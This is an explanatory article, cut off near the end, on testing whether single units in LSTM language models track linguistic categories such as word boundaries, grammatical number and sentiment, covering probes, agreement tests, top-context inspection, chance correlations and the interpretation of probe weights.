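# Testing whether a single unit in a recurrent language model tracks a linguistic category

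## What it means for one unit to track a category

A recurrent language model is a neural network that processes a text one word or character at a time and, after each one, assigns a probability to every word or character that could come next. Earlier text can affect the next prediction only through the model's state, a fixed-length list of numbers that the model updates at every step. Each position in the list is a unit, and its value at a given point in the text is its activation. Recurrent models led language processing until transformers, which can access every earlier word directly, displaced them in the years after 2017.

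Researchers who plotted activations against text found that some units seemed to track linguistic categories. One unit's activation would rise at the ends of words, while another's would take one value after plural subjects and a different value after singular ones. Researchers gave such units names like "the word unit" and "the plural unit". These names can express a modest observation or a strong claim about how the network works, and evidence for the observation often doesn't support the claim.

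### From text to prediction

The character model that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) studied in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* is small enough to walk through. It has one layer of 256 units and learned from the first seven million characters of English Wikipedia, with the space treated as one more character. At each step the model looks up a vector for the current character, combines it with the state left over from the previous step, and so obtains a new state h_t. It then computes a score for every character in its alphabet and turns the scores into probabilities:

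p(next character = c) = softmax(W h_t + b)_c

Softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The matrix W holds one weight for each pair of unit and character, so a unit with a high activation raises the probability of characters for which its weight is positive and lowers the probability of those for which it is negative. A word-level model works the same way, with words in place of characters.

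This network, like most of those in the literature on single units, is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997 because the training signal in simpler recurrent networks fades over many steps. The state of an LSTM has two parts, an internal memory C_t (the cell state) and a gated version of it, h_t (the hidden state), which goes to the output and to the next step. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the update rules as:

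C_t = f_t∘C_{t−1} + i_t∘C̃_t

h_t = o_t∘tanh(C_t)

The sign ∘ means multiplication unit by unit, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. C̃_t is the candidate, the new content that may be written at this step. The letters f, i and o stand for three gates. For every unit at every step, the network computes a value between 0 and 1 for each gate from the current input and the previous hidden state. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that they are called gates because multiplying by zero cuts off the flow and multiplying by one lets all of it through.

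- The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state survives. The name misleads a little, since a value of one means that the unit keeps everything. The 1997 design had no such gate; Gers and colleagues added it in 2000, according to the survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023).
- The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state.
- The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state.

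Suppose a unit's cell state is 0.8. If the forget gate f is 1 and the input gate i is 0 at the next word, the cell state stays at 0.8. If f is 0, i is 1 and the candidate value is −0.5, the cell state becomes −0.5. If the cell state is 0.8 and the output gate is 0.1, the hidden state is 0.1 × tanh(0.8), or about 0.07. The unit then appears nearly inactive in the hidden state but strongly active in the cell state at the same word, so a statement about its activation is incomplete unless it specifies which state was measured.

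### The categories

An early finding was that single units can track word boundaries. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez describe a unit whose activation peaks at the ends of words, and Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, report boundary-tracking units even in networks trained on text without spaces. Researchers have studied grammatical number (singular or plural) most closely.

Work on part of speech has mostly looked at many units together. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez recovered the right tag for 87% of words from their model's whole state, which leaves open whether any single unit would have been enough. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) examined single neurons in three transformers and one recurrent model, ELMo, and found some classes, including interjections, in fewer neurons than others. For gender, *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*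 (2026) reports that most of the gender-selective neurons in a non-recurrent model responded to the neuter, and comparatively few to the feminine or masculine, so a claim about "a gender unit" should specify which gender. For sentiment, a semantic category, Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 a single unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative.

A unit has to track these categories over different lengths of text. A boundary lasts for one character. The unit has to retain the number of a subject until the verb, perhaps ten words later, and sentiment can stay the same for a whole paragraph.

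Two units can both track grammatical number but follow different nouns. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a 50-unit LSTM directly to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. One unit stored the number of the main subject throughout the sentence, while another followed the number of the most recent noun. The two would be hard to tell apart in a sentence with only one noun, and either could be called a "number unit".

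### Probes

Looking at plots is impractical for a thousand units, so most studies use a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs labelled text through a trained language model without changing the model, records the activations, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. This classifier is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability that the word is, say, plural. The smallest probe is a threshold classifier, which uses one unit and one cut-off value.

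The researcher trains the probe on one part of the labelled examples, the training set, and scores it on another, the test set, because a probe with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in a small sample. The choice of examples for each set matters just as much. Hahn and Baroni wanted to know whether their German character model had anything like an abstract plural or only a record of plural endings. They trained a probe on nouns that form the plural with -n, -s or -e and tested it on nouns that form it otherwise, for instance by a change of vowel alone (*Apfel*, *Äpfel*). They matched singulars and plurals for length and balanced the final -e so that the probe could not use either to identify plurals. The probe reached 71.5% on the plural classes from its training and 60.8% on the vowel-change nouns, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a comparison network that had only learned to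 spell words in isolation scored 61.4% and 51.9%. The language model therefore carried some number information that was independent of the ending, though less than a test on familiar endings alone would have suggested.

Belinkov reviews two further checks. The first is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, where it often does better than expected. The second is to give every word type a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels, which it can do only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed this second check as a control task, call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random labels its selectivity.

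### The number agreement task

A probe shows what one can read out of the state. To see what the model does with number, researchers look at verbs. English present-tense verbs agree with their subject, and the subject need not be the nearest noun:

*The boys near the car greet …*

In "the boys near the car greet", the correct verb form depends on "boys". The word "car" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would prefer "greets". In the number agreement task, the researcher feeds the model everything up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The model passes if P(greet | the boys near the car) is higher than P(greets | the boys near the car).

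Linzen and colleagues introduced the task for neural networks, and their data show why attractors matter so much. About 68% of the subjects in their Wikipedia sentences were singular, so a model that always chose the singular would be right about 68% of the time. Most sentences are easy enough that a network given only the common nouns before the verb, in order, was wrong just 4.2% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, that network's error rate rose to 46.4%, while the error rate of the network given every word stayed near 6%.

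Those networks had been trained directly on verb number. Ordinary language models, which only learn to predict the next word, did badly in the same study, worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and the study concluded that next-word prediction is not enough to learn agreement. About two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned that conclusion. Its LSTM language models were trained on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, with about 90 million words per language, including validation data, and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. The English model greatly outperformed the earlier language models on the earlier test sentences and came close to the network trained directly on number.

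They also built a harder test, with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and a nonsense version that replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, so that knowing which nouns and verbs usually go together was no help. The Italian models scored 92.1% on the real sentences and 85.5% on the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for Italian speakers. Scores were lowest in English, at 81.0% and 74.1%, but the English test had only 41 original sentences.

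The English model from this work became a standard model to study. It has two layers of 650 units each, which Lakretz and colleagues label 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second. The model's state must encode the subject's grammatical number when the verb is due, because the model could not otherwise get so many attractor sentences right, but this does not show whether a single unit encodes it.

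### Five things that "the plural unit" can mean

Someone who calls a unit the plural unit may have any of the following in mind.

- **Correlation.** The unit's activation differs, on average, between plural and singular cases.
- **Sufficiency.** The unit alone is enough to predict the category in new text, with a threshold classifier and at some stated accuracy.
- **Specificity.** The unit responds to nothing else. The usual word for such a unit is monosemantic; a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, which is what one would expect if a network stores more concepts than it has units (superposition).
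- **Uniqueness.** No other unit, and no combination of other units, holds the information.
- **Use.** The network's own predictions depend on the unit in the way the name implies, so that a change in its value changes the verb.

An invented example shows how much tracking a noun's ending can differ from tracking grammatical number. Suppose a character model has a unit A whose activation rises whenever a noun ends in the letter s, and a unit B whose activation follows the actual number of the subject. The table gives their rounded hidden-state activations after eight nouns.

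| Subject noun | Number | Unit A | Unit B | Verb the model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys, girls, dogs | plural | 1 | 1 | greet |
| children | plural | 0 | 1 | greet |
| boy, girl, dog | singular | 0 | −1 | greets |
| boss | singular | 1 | −1 | greets |

Suppose also that the model's score for "greet" minus its score for "greets" is 4 × B + 0 × A, and that A has no connection to B. A affects only the probability that an apostrophe comes next.

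Unit A correlates with plurality, averaging 0.75 after plural nouns and 0.25 after singular ones. But the best cut-off classifies only six of the eight nouns correctly, so A alone is not enough to determine a noun's number. A also responds to the singular noun "boss", so it is not specific to plurals. Unit B encodes the same information more accurately. Changing A's value would not affect the choice of verb form, because A has zero weight in that choice.

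Without "children" and "boss" in the list, unit A predicts number perfectly, even though the network is the same. A researcher who had tested only regular nouns would have reported a plural unit with 100% accuracy. Hahn and Baroni split nouns by plural class to avoid this mistake.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could read, and whether the system uses it. Correlation corresponds to the first aspect. A single cut-off corresponds to the third, since it is about as easy to read as a format can be. Specificity and uniqueness have no counterpart in the list because they arise only when one unit is singled out from the rest of the state. Baker and colleagues also point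 out that correlation alone cannot settle what a state is about. Unit A correlates with plurality, with a final s and with a coming apostrophe, and that evidence supports all three labels equally.

A system that uses information always uses it for something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's account of representation in language processing, in which the test is whether the system uses the information to perform a particular task. Unit A passes this test for apostrophes but not for verbs.

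Real networks show the same gap between the information present and the information used, although the clearest demonstrations come from transformers. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons in multilingual models by their relevance to categories such as number and gender. The rankings that worked best for a probe were not the best at identifying the neurons whose alteration most affected the model's predictions, though the two sets overlapped. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke the activations of a small transformer, Pythia-70M, into a larger set of features and found that more of them marked plural nouns than affected the verb when altered.

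A recurrent network has access to earlier text only through its state. If a single unit were the only place where the subject's number survived, and the network still chose the right verb across an attractor, the network must have used the number stored in that unit, and no intervention would be needed to show this. But this argument holds only if no trace of the number is spread over the remaining units. That condition fails in the Gulordava model, at least for the first few words after the subject, where Lakretz and colleagues could still decode the subject's number after excluding the two units that mattered most for long-distance agreement.

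## Watching the unit as the network reads text

Researchers first looked for units that track categories by colouring text according to a unit's activation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained character-level models on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then picked a unit and printed a passage with each character coloured by the unit's activation at that point. The activation was the tanh of the unit's cell state, so it ranged from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). If a unit tracks some property of the text, the colour changes where the property changes.

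One unit switched on inside quotation marks. Another tracked the position in the line, with an activation that started high and fell a little with every character until the next line break. In the kernel code, some units switched on inside comments or strings, or inside the brackets after an *if*, and others had activations that rose with the depth of indentation.

Training used 100-character stretches of text, so it could not directly train the network to retain information about an opening quotation mark for longer than that. In the printed example, the quotation unit still stayed on for about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first develop on shorter quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

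Karpathy and colleagues read these values from the cell state. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes an interactive tool for the same kind of inspection and also reports that cell states were easier to work with. But the output layer receives the hidden state. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly shut (below 0.1). Several forget gates were open almost all the time, which lets their units hold a value for a very long time. No output gate was consistently open or shut, so a unit that is solid blue through a whole quotation may show in the hidden state at some characters and not at others.

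Researchers also choose which coloured passages to print. Karpathy and colleagues did not report how often the quotation unit missed a quotation or switched on outside one, and a reader can't work that out from a few lines of text.

### Listing the strongest contexts

Another way to inspect a unit is to run a large text through the network and list the places where the unit's activation is most extreme. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did this for their 256-unit character LSTM by feeding its training text back in. For each unit, they examined the five characters with the highest absolute activation, along with up to 13 characters before each one. They could see a pattern by eye in the lists for about 40 units.

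They named three of these units. The "Latinate suffix" unit peaked at the ends of strings such as "the concentra", "Reyes introdu" and "in inform", which could all continue with a form of the suffix *-ion*. The "punctuation" unit peaked at full stops and closing brackets. The "word" unit peaked at the last letter of "predictions", "relativism", "contributions", "contract" and "connections".

Five contexts are very few to base a name on. All five for the punctuation unit have a year just before the punctuation mark, as in "in 1921." and "(1993-1998)", so "punctuation after a year" fits the list as well as "closing punctuation" does. The five for the word unit are all longish words of Latin origin. One of them, "were contract", probably continues as "contracted", which would put the peak inside a word. Ranking by absolute value also puts strongly positive and strongly negative activations in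 the same list. If a unit is at +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, the list would mix plurals with singulars and might look like noise.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also plotted the word unit's activation over the phrase "its daily paper) grew accordingly". The activation often peaked at the ends of words, but also after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

The unit could also be responding to the likelihood of a space, since a space usually follows the end of a word. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez gave two reasons to doubt this. The unit didn't peak at the closing bracket after "paper", although a space is very likely there. And across the whole training set, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability the model gave to a following space was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

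The low correlation makes it hard to call the unit a space predictor, and it also casts doubt on the name "word unit". The model's predicted probability of a space should be high at most word ends and low elsewhere, so a unit that peaked at nearly every word end and nowhere else would have correlated strongly with that probability, whatever its role in the network. A correlation of 0.08 suggests that the unit often peaks inside words or often fails to peak at their ends. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez preferred a looser description, the end of a familiar, repeated pattern, which fits better because such patterns often end inside a word, just before a suffix. Their analysis of the unit does not include its correlation with actual word ends, which would have shown how well "word unit" fits.

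### Scanning every unit for word boundaries

Hahn and Baroni could rule out the space explanation because they trained their English, German and Italian models on Wikipedia text without spaces, so no unit could have learned to predict one. They also scanned the units by computing correlations instead of reading activations by eye. They drew 10,000 positions from the training text, half at the last character of a word and half at the beginning or in the middle, and computed the correlation between each unit's activation and a label that was 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere.

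With equal numbers of both kinds of position, the correlation has a simple form:

r = (m₁ − m₀) / 2s

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation at word ends, m₀ is its average at the other positions, and s is the standard deviation of its activation over all positions. A correlation of 0.69 therefore means the two averages are 1.38 standard deviations apart, so the two groups still overlap a good deal.

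Very few units scored high. The best in the LSTMs reached 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. In simple recurrent networks without gates, the best reached 0.40, 0.46 and 0.46, respectively. Hahn and Baroni nearly missed all of these units because an early version of their analysis set an arbitrary minimum of 0.70, just above the best score. They looked again because a reviewer encouraged them to. An arbitrary cut-off can exclude useful units or let in useless ones, so it is safer to report the best scores and then test the units behind them.

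They tested theirs with a threshold classifier, and compared it with a probe that had access to the full hidden layer. In the first test, both learned from 1,000 characters of running text and then had to find the word ends in a million more. The score is F1, which combines the share of marked positions that really are word ends with the share of real word ends that the classifier marks. Running text is full of frequent words, so a classifier can score well by recognising those. The second test was stricter. It used equal numbers of word ends and other positions, and no test word appeared among the 1,000 training examples. Guessing gives 50% there. The results for the LSTMs were:

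| Language | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, all units (F1) | New words, one unit (accuracy, %) | New words, all units (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

On running text, the boundary unit alone scored within about five to seven points of the whole layer. On new words it was right at roughly three positions in four, and in English the whole layer did much better. The boundary unit therefore carries much of the information about word ends, but other units add to it. In the simple recurrent networks, the information was more spread out. The gap on running text was wider, with F1 scores of 65.6 to 71.3 for one unit and 85.0 to 91.5 for the whole layer.

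On new words in German, the single unit scored higher than a probe that used all the units, including that one. This looks odd, because the larger probe could have given every other unit a weight of zero, and with unlimited training data it would hardly ever do worse. But it had only 1,000 examples and at least as many weights, so it probably fitted chance patterns. If so, its score is a poor guide to how much information can be read from the state.

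### What the boundary unit marks

Hahn and Baroni also plotted the units over randomly drawn strings of 40 characters. Most peaks fell at word ends, and many of the others had an obvious explanation. The English unit peaked after "co" in "co-produced", and after "but" in the surname "Buttrich", where the model, reading from left to right, had not yet reached the rest of the name. The German unit's peaks divided *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task") into *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*. The Italian unit did not peak inside *in seguito a* ("following"), a fixed phrase of three words.

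To see whether this was typical, they examined the German threshold classifier's most frequent errors on the stricter test. Of the 30 most common places where it missed a word end, 24 were inside frequent sequences of function words or similar items, such as *bis zu* ("up to") and *je nach* ("depending on"), and three were inside city names such as *Los Angeles*. The remaining three came after *Bau* ("building") when it was followed by *von*, *der* or *des*.

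They then examined the 30 strings of three or more letters that the classifier most often wrongly cut out of longer words. Several were prefixes that also occur as separate words (*auf*, *nach*), parts of compounds (*haupt*, *Land*) or suffixes (*-lich*). A few were function words that happen to occur inside other words, like *sie* ("she") in *sieben* ("seven"). Only three, *rie*, *run* and *ter*, had no clear interpretation.

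Hahn and Baroni concluded that the unit tracks salient linguistic boundaries at several levels, most often the ends of words. The errors support this description much better than "word boundary unit". But "salient boundary" is a loose term, and Hahn and Baroni chose it after seeing the errors. The unit could instead be tracking the model's uncertainty about the next character, which would also fit most of the errors. For example, the next letter is harder to predict after *haupt* than after *haup*. Correlating the unit's activation with the model's uncertainty would be an easy check, similar to the one Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used for the space explanation.

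### The best of several thousand units

A scan always finds a best-scoring unit, even when no unit has anything to do with the category. That unit's score depends on the number of units and the number of labelled examples.

Suppose a network has 4,096 units, as Hahn and Baroni's simple recurrent networks did with their two layers of 2,048. Suppose also that all of them are irrelevant to grammatical number and independent of one another, and that a researcher scans them with 100 labelled nouns. The true correlation of every unit with the label is zero. In a sample of 100, though, the measured correlation of any one unit varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1. A single unit would very rarely stray to three or four times that distance. Among 4,096 units, some unit almost certainly will. For m units and n examples, a standard approximation for the largest chance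 correlation is:

r_max ≈ √(2 ln m / n) = √(2 × 8.32 / 100) ≈ 0.41

The approximation is slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.37. With a single cut-off, a unit with that correlation would sort roughly 65% of the 100 nouns correctly, but its accuracy would fall to about 50% on 100 new nouns.

Adding examples lowers the figure expected by chance far more than removing units does. Cutting the network to 400 units lowers it only from about 0.41 to 0.35, because m enters through its logarithm. (Correlation between real units has a similar effect to having fewer of them.) Raising the number of examples to 10,000 lowers it to about 0.04. Hahn and Baroni used 10,000 positions, and even the weakest of their selected units, at 0.40, is about ten times the chance figure. Positions from the same text are not fully independent, since common words recur, but their effective number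 would have to fall to around 100 before chance could explain the result.

As with probes, the remedy is to choose the unit on one set of examples and measure it on another. This matters even for units that do track the category, because the highest-scoring unit in a scan has usually benefited from some luck, and its score on the first set will be too high. Hahn and Baroni picked their units on training text and scored the classifiers on held-out text, so selection did not inflate the scores in the table. A researcher can also shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole scan many times. The best scores from the shuffled scans show how high a score luck alone can produce in that network, without assuming that its units are independent.

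Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that researchers should likewise not test a verbal description of a unit on the data that suggested it. The risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real one is greater with such descriptions. A scan for word ends tests one category, so the number of comparisons equals the number of units. Someone who reads the top contexts of 256 units and accepts any pattern is testing an unknown number of categories, and no formula gives the number of patterns to expect by chance.

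### How far to trust a description drawn from top contexts

One can still measure that number by showing people contexts from something that isn't a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a transformer, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons. They also collected the ten that scored highest along each of 33 random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of all the neurons, and added 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random or top-scoring. Both found one for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

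A readable list of top sentences was therefore not evidence that the neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result partly to the layout of BERT's internal space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours, so they tend to resemble one another.

The patterns also changed with the text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia passages began with dates. Sentences from novels showed neither pattern. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the study reports no confidence intervals and, with only 25 neurons and 33 directions, could have missed a moderate difference between the two. Both neurons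 and directions differed from the random sentences by too much for this limitation to matter.

These percentages can't be assumed to apply to a character LSTM, where contexts are a few letters long and the state is built differently, but the same comparison with random directions is easy to make there. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez counted about 40 readable units but reported no such comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern comes from the units and how much from the text and the state as a whole.

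Top contexts also leave out most of what a unit does. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active for only the first three. "Pet" and "animal" describe those three equally well, and the other pictures are needed to rule out "animal". They also tested the scores that researchers use to grade descriptions. They took the correct labels for a neuron and added about as many wrong ones at random, which should lower the score. A score based only on the strongest inputs fell for none of the neurons. Correlation over an unbiased sample fell for more than 99% of them, but for only about 60% when the strongest inputs made up half of the sample. Hahn and Baroni avoided this bias because they chose positions by label, without regard to activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same lesson to human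 raters, using them to estimate how well a description correlates with the activations over all inputs instead of asking the usual question of whether it fits the top ones.

Weaker activations can have a different meaning from strong ones. Most recent evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a transformer's activations as a much longer list of "features", of which only a few are active at once. These features are meant to give cleaner categories than single neurons do, so they should be easier to describe correctly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) nevertheless shows a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to "shuttle" in other senses and to an aircraft carrier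 called *Enterprise*. A list of each feature's top five contexts would have missed these weaker responses.

Language models now write most such descriptions, with mixed results. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, discuss the best-known attempt, from 2023, in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL using text that strongly activated them. A model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and only about 1,000 of the descriptions (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf note that the predicting model may have caused some of the failures.

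In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that different language models often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature. Their system collects three descriptions per feature for comparison and shows the user examples from four levels of activation, from weak to strong. One category of failure, "missed syntax", covers descriptions that overlook a shared form, such as an affix or part of a word. This failure is a particular concern when looking for a plural or boundary unit.

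The opposite mistake, giving a grammatical label to something that isn't grammatical, also occurs. In a case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature had been described as "third-person singular verbs", but new text written to fit that description failed to activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses the case to promote its own method of writing descriptions, so it is little evidence of how common such errors are. But the check takes little effort and works just as well on an LSTM. It consists of writing new sentences that fit the label, with words that were not in the top contexts, and seeing whether the unit responds.

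## Reading the weights of a classifier

Hahn and Baroni's scan treated each unit separately. A researcher can instead train one probe on the whole state and see which units receive the largest weights. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used this method in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* to find the sentiment unit, the best-known example. Lakretz and colleagues also first picked out a syntax unit by its regression weight. But weights and correlations measure different things, and a unit can have a large weight even if its activation carries no information about the category.

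### What a weight measures

Logistic regression, the usual probe, computes

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(b + Σ_j w_j h_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y is 1 for cases in the category (plural, for example) and 0 for the rest, h_j is the activation of unit j, w_j is its weight and b is a constant. The sum inside σ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds P / (1 − P). If a unit has a weight of 2 and its activation rises by 0.5 while the other activations stay the same, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

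In a real network, when one unit's activation changes, the others usually change too. A unit's correlation with plurality measures how its activation differs between plural and singular cases while the other units vary as they normally do. Its weight in the probe measures what it adds to the prediction given the activations of all the others.

Training chooses the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. To keep the probe from fitting chance patterns, researchers add a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

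L2: prediction error + λ Σ_j w_j²

L1: prediction error + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two penalties differ most near zero, where raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ under L1 but only 0.0001λ under L2. An L2 probe therefore gives nearly every unit at least a small weight. An L1 probe keeps a unit's weight at exactly zero unless using the unit improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so often only a few units have nonzero weights.

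### How the sentiment unit came to light

Radford and colleagues trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character also changes how the previous hidden state enters the update. It had one layer of 4,096 units and predicted text one byte at a time (in English, a byte is usually one character). They trained it without sentiment labels on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. A single pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors.

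They then ran labelled sentences and reviews through the finished model. They took the cell state after the last character of each text and applied tanh, which put every value between −1 and 1. They trained a logistic regression probe on the resulting 4,096 numbers from each text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models.

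Radford and colleagues gave the probe an L1 penalty because they found that it worked better than L2 when labelled examples were very scarce. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that, with only 11 labelled sentences, the L1 probe matched an earlier network that had needed 6,920. It also says the probe "used surprisingly few of the learned units", which led Radford and colleagues to inspect the units' relative contributions on several datasets. They found one unit that tracked sentiment by itself. With a single cut-off, it classified 92.30% of a set of IMDB film reviews correctly.

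Radford and colleagues regarded the advantage of L1 as a clue that single units matter, and there is a mathematical reason to agree. Rotating the state replaces its 4,096 activations with 4,096 mixtures of them that preserve all distances. An L2 probe trained on the rotated state would make the same predictions, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so its accuracy is no evidence that single units matter. A rotation does change the sum of absolute weights, and an L1 probe needs fewer examples when a few of the original units hold most of the information. They suggest that the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage the network to store a category in one unit.

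### The same unit in other networks

Radford and colleagues published the trained model in *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest trained one probe on the Stanford sentences with the released model and another with their own reproduction of it. They plotted the weights of both probes, and each plot has one strongly predictive unit. In their reproduction the unit has the opposite sign, as it did in a reproduction by Nvidia.

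The change of sign is no reason for doubt, because the sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of all the weights that feed a unit's candidate value also reverses the sign of the candidate, the unit's cell state and, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), its hidden state. Reversing every weight that multiplies this hidden state (at the gates, the other candidates and the output) then leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Every trained LSTM therefore has an equivalent version in which the unit is high for negative reviews, and the random starting weights determine which version training produces. The unit's position in the list is also arbitrary.

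Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that such units are a product of this kind of network rather than a one-off. However, the unit stood out less when they averaged the state over the whole text instead of taking its final value, because more units then received large weights.

Denk (2018) made the search a rule in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* by training the probe and selecting the unit with the largest absolute weight. In smaller LSTMs, this rule found a sentiment unit when the language model had been trained on enough reviews. With only 200,000 reviews, no sentiment unit developed, but the rule still selected unit 132 of 1,024. In a model trained on song lyrics, it selected unit 500 as the unit for happy and sad moods, although Denk concluded that no mood unit had developed.

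Like the best unit in a scan, the unit with the largest weight needs a further test, even if it scores nearly as well as the full probe. In preliminary work with another implementation, Denk's supposed mood unit scored 61% alone and all the units together scored 62%, but the scores were close because the full probe was itself poor.

### Units on different scales

A weight is a change in log-odds per unit of activation, so its size depends on how much the activation varies. Suppose unit A has a weight of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while unit B has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A change of one standard deviation shifts the log-odds by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for A and by 2 × 0.5 = 1 for B. B typically has twice the effect on the probe's log-odds, although A's weight is 25 times as large.

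Penalties can produce the opposite error. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.01 after every plural subject and −0.01 after every singular one. The unit tracks number perfectly, but it would need a weight of 200 to move the log-odds by 2 in either direction. The L1 penalty on that weight is a hundred times the penalty on a weight of 2, so the probe may put more weight on a less accurate unit with a wider range.

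Radford and colleagues apply tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1, but some units can still vary far more than others within that range. A unit's weight also depends on whether the probe uses its hidden state or its cell state. If the unit's output gate is nearly shut, its hidden state varies much less than its cell state and needs a correspondingly larger weight.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, demonstrate the problem with two simulated activations, only one of which carries the concept. When they multiplied that activation by 1,000, its weight shrank in proportion, and the weight vector no longer pointed towards the concept. Putting all the activations on the same scale before training prevents this, but they note that researchers often skip this step.

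### Copies of the same unit

Suppose that two units always have the same activation and that the best prediction needs a total weight of 2 on it. Any division of this total between the units gives the same predictions, so the penalty determines the split. The L2 penalty is 4λ for weights of 2 and 0 but 2λ for weights of 1 and 1, so the probe splits the weight equally. With 100 copies, each would get a weight of 0.02, and no unit would stand out in the plot, even though any one of them would be enough to make the same predictions.

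Under L1, both divisions incur a penalty of 2λ, as does any other split into two positive weights. The fitting procedure may then settle on 2 and 0, and which unit keeps the weight depends on arbitrary details of the procedure. Real units are never exact copies, but near-copies behave similarly. If one is slightly more accurate or has a slightly wider range, an L1 probe can give it nearly all the weight and set the other to zero.

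The single large weight for sentiment is weak evidence that no other unit carries the information, because the L1 penalty could have pushed the weight of a nearly identical unit to zero. Donnelly and Roegiest checked this by removing the sentiment unit from the probe's input and retraining the probe, and accuracy barely changed.

### Units that cancel noise

The most misleading case is a unit with a large weight and no information about the category. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings, where researchers also train classifiers on many channels and then read the weights. Put in terms of units, it is

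h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

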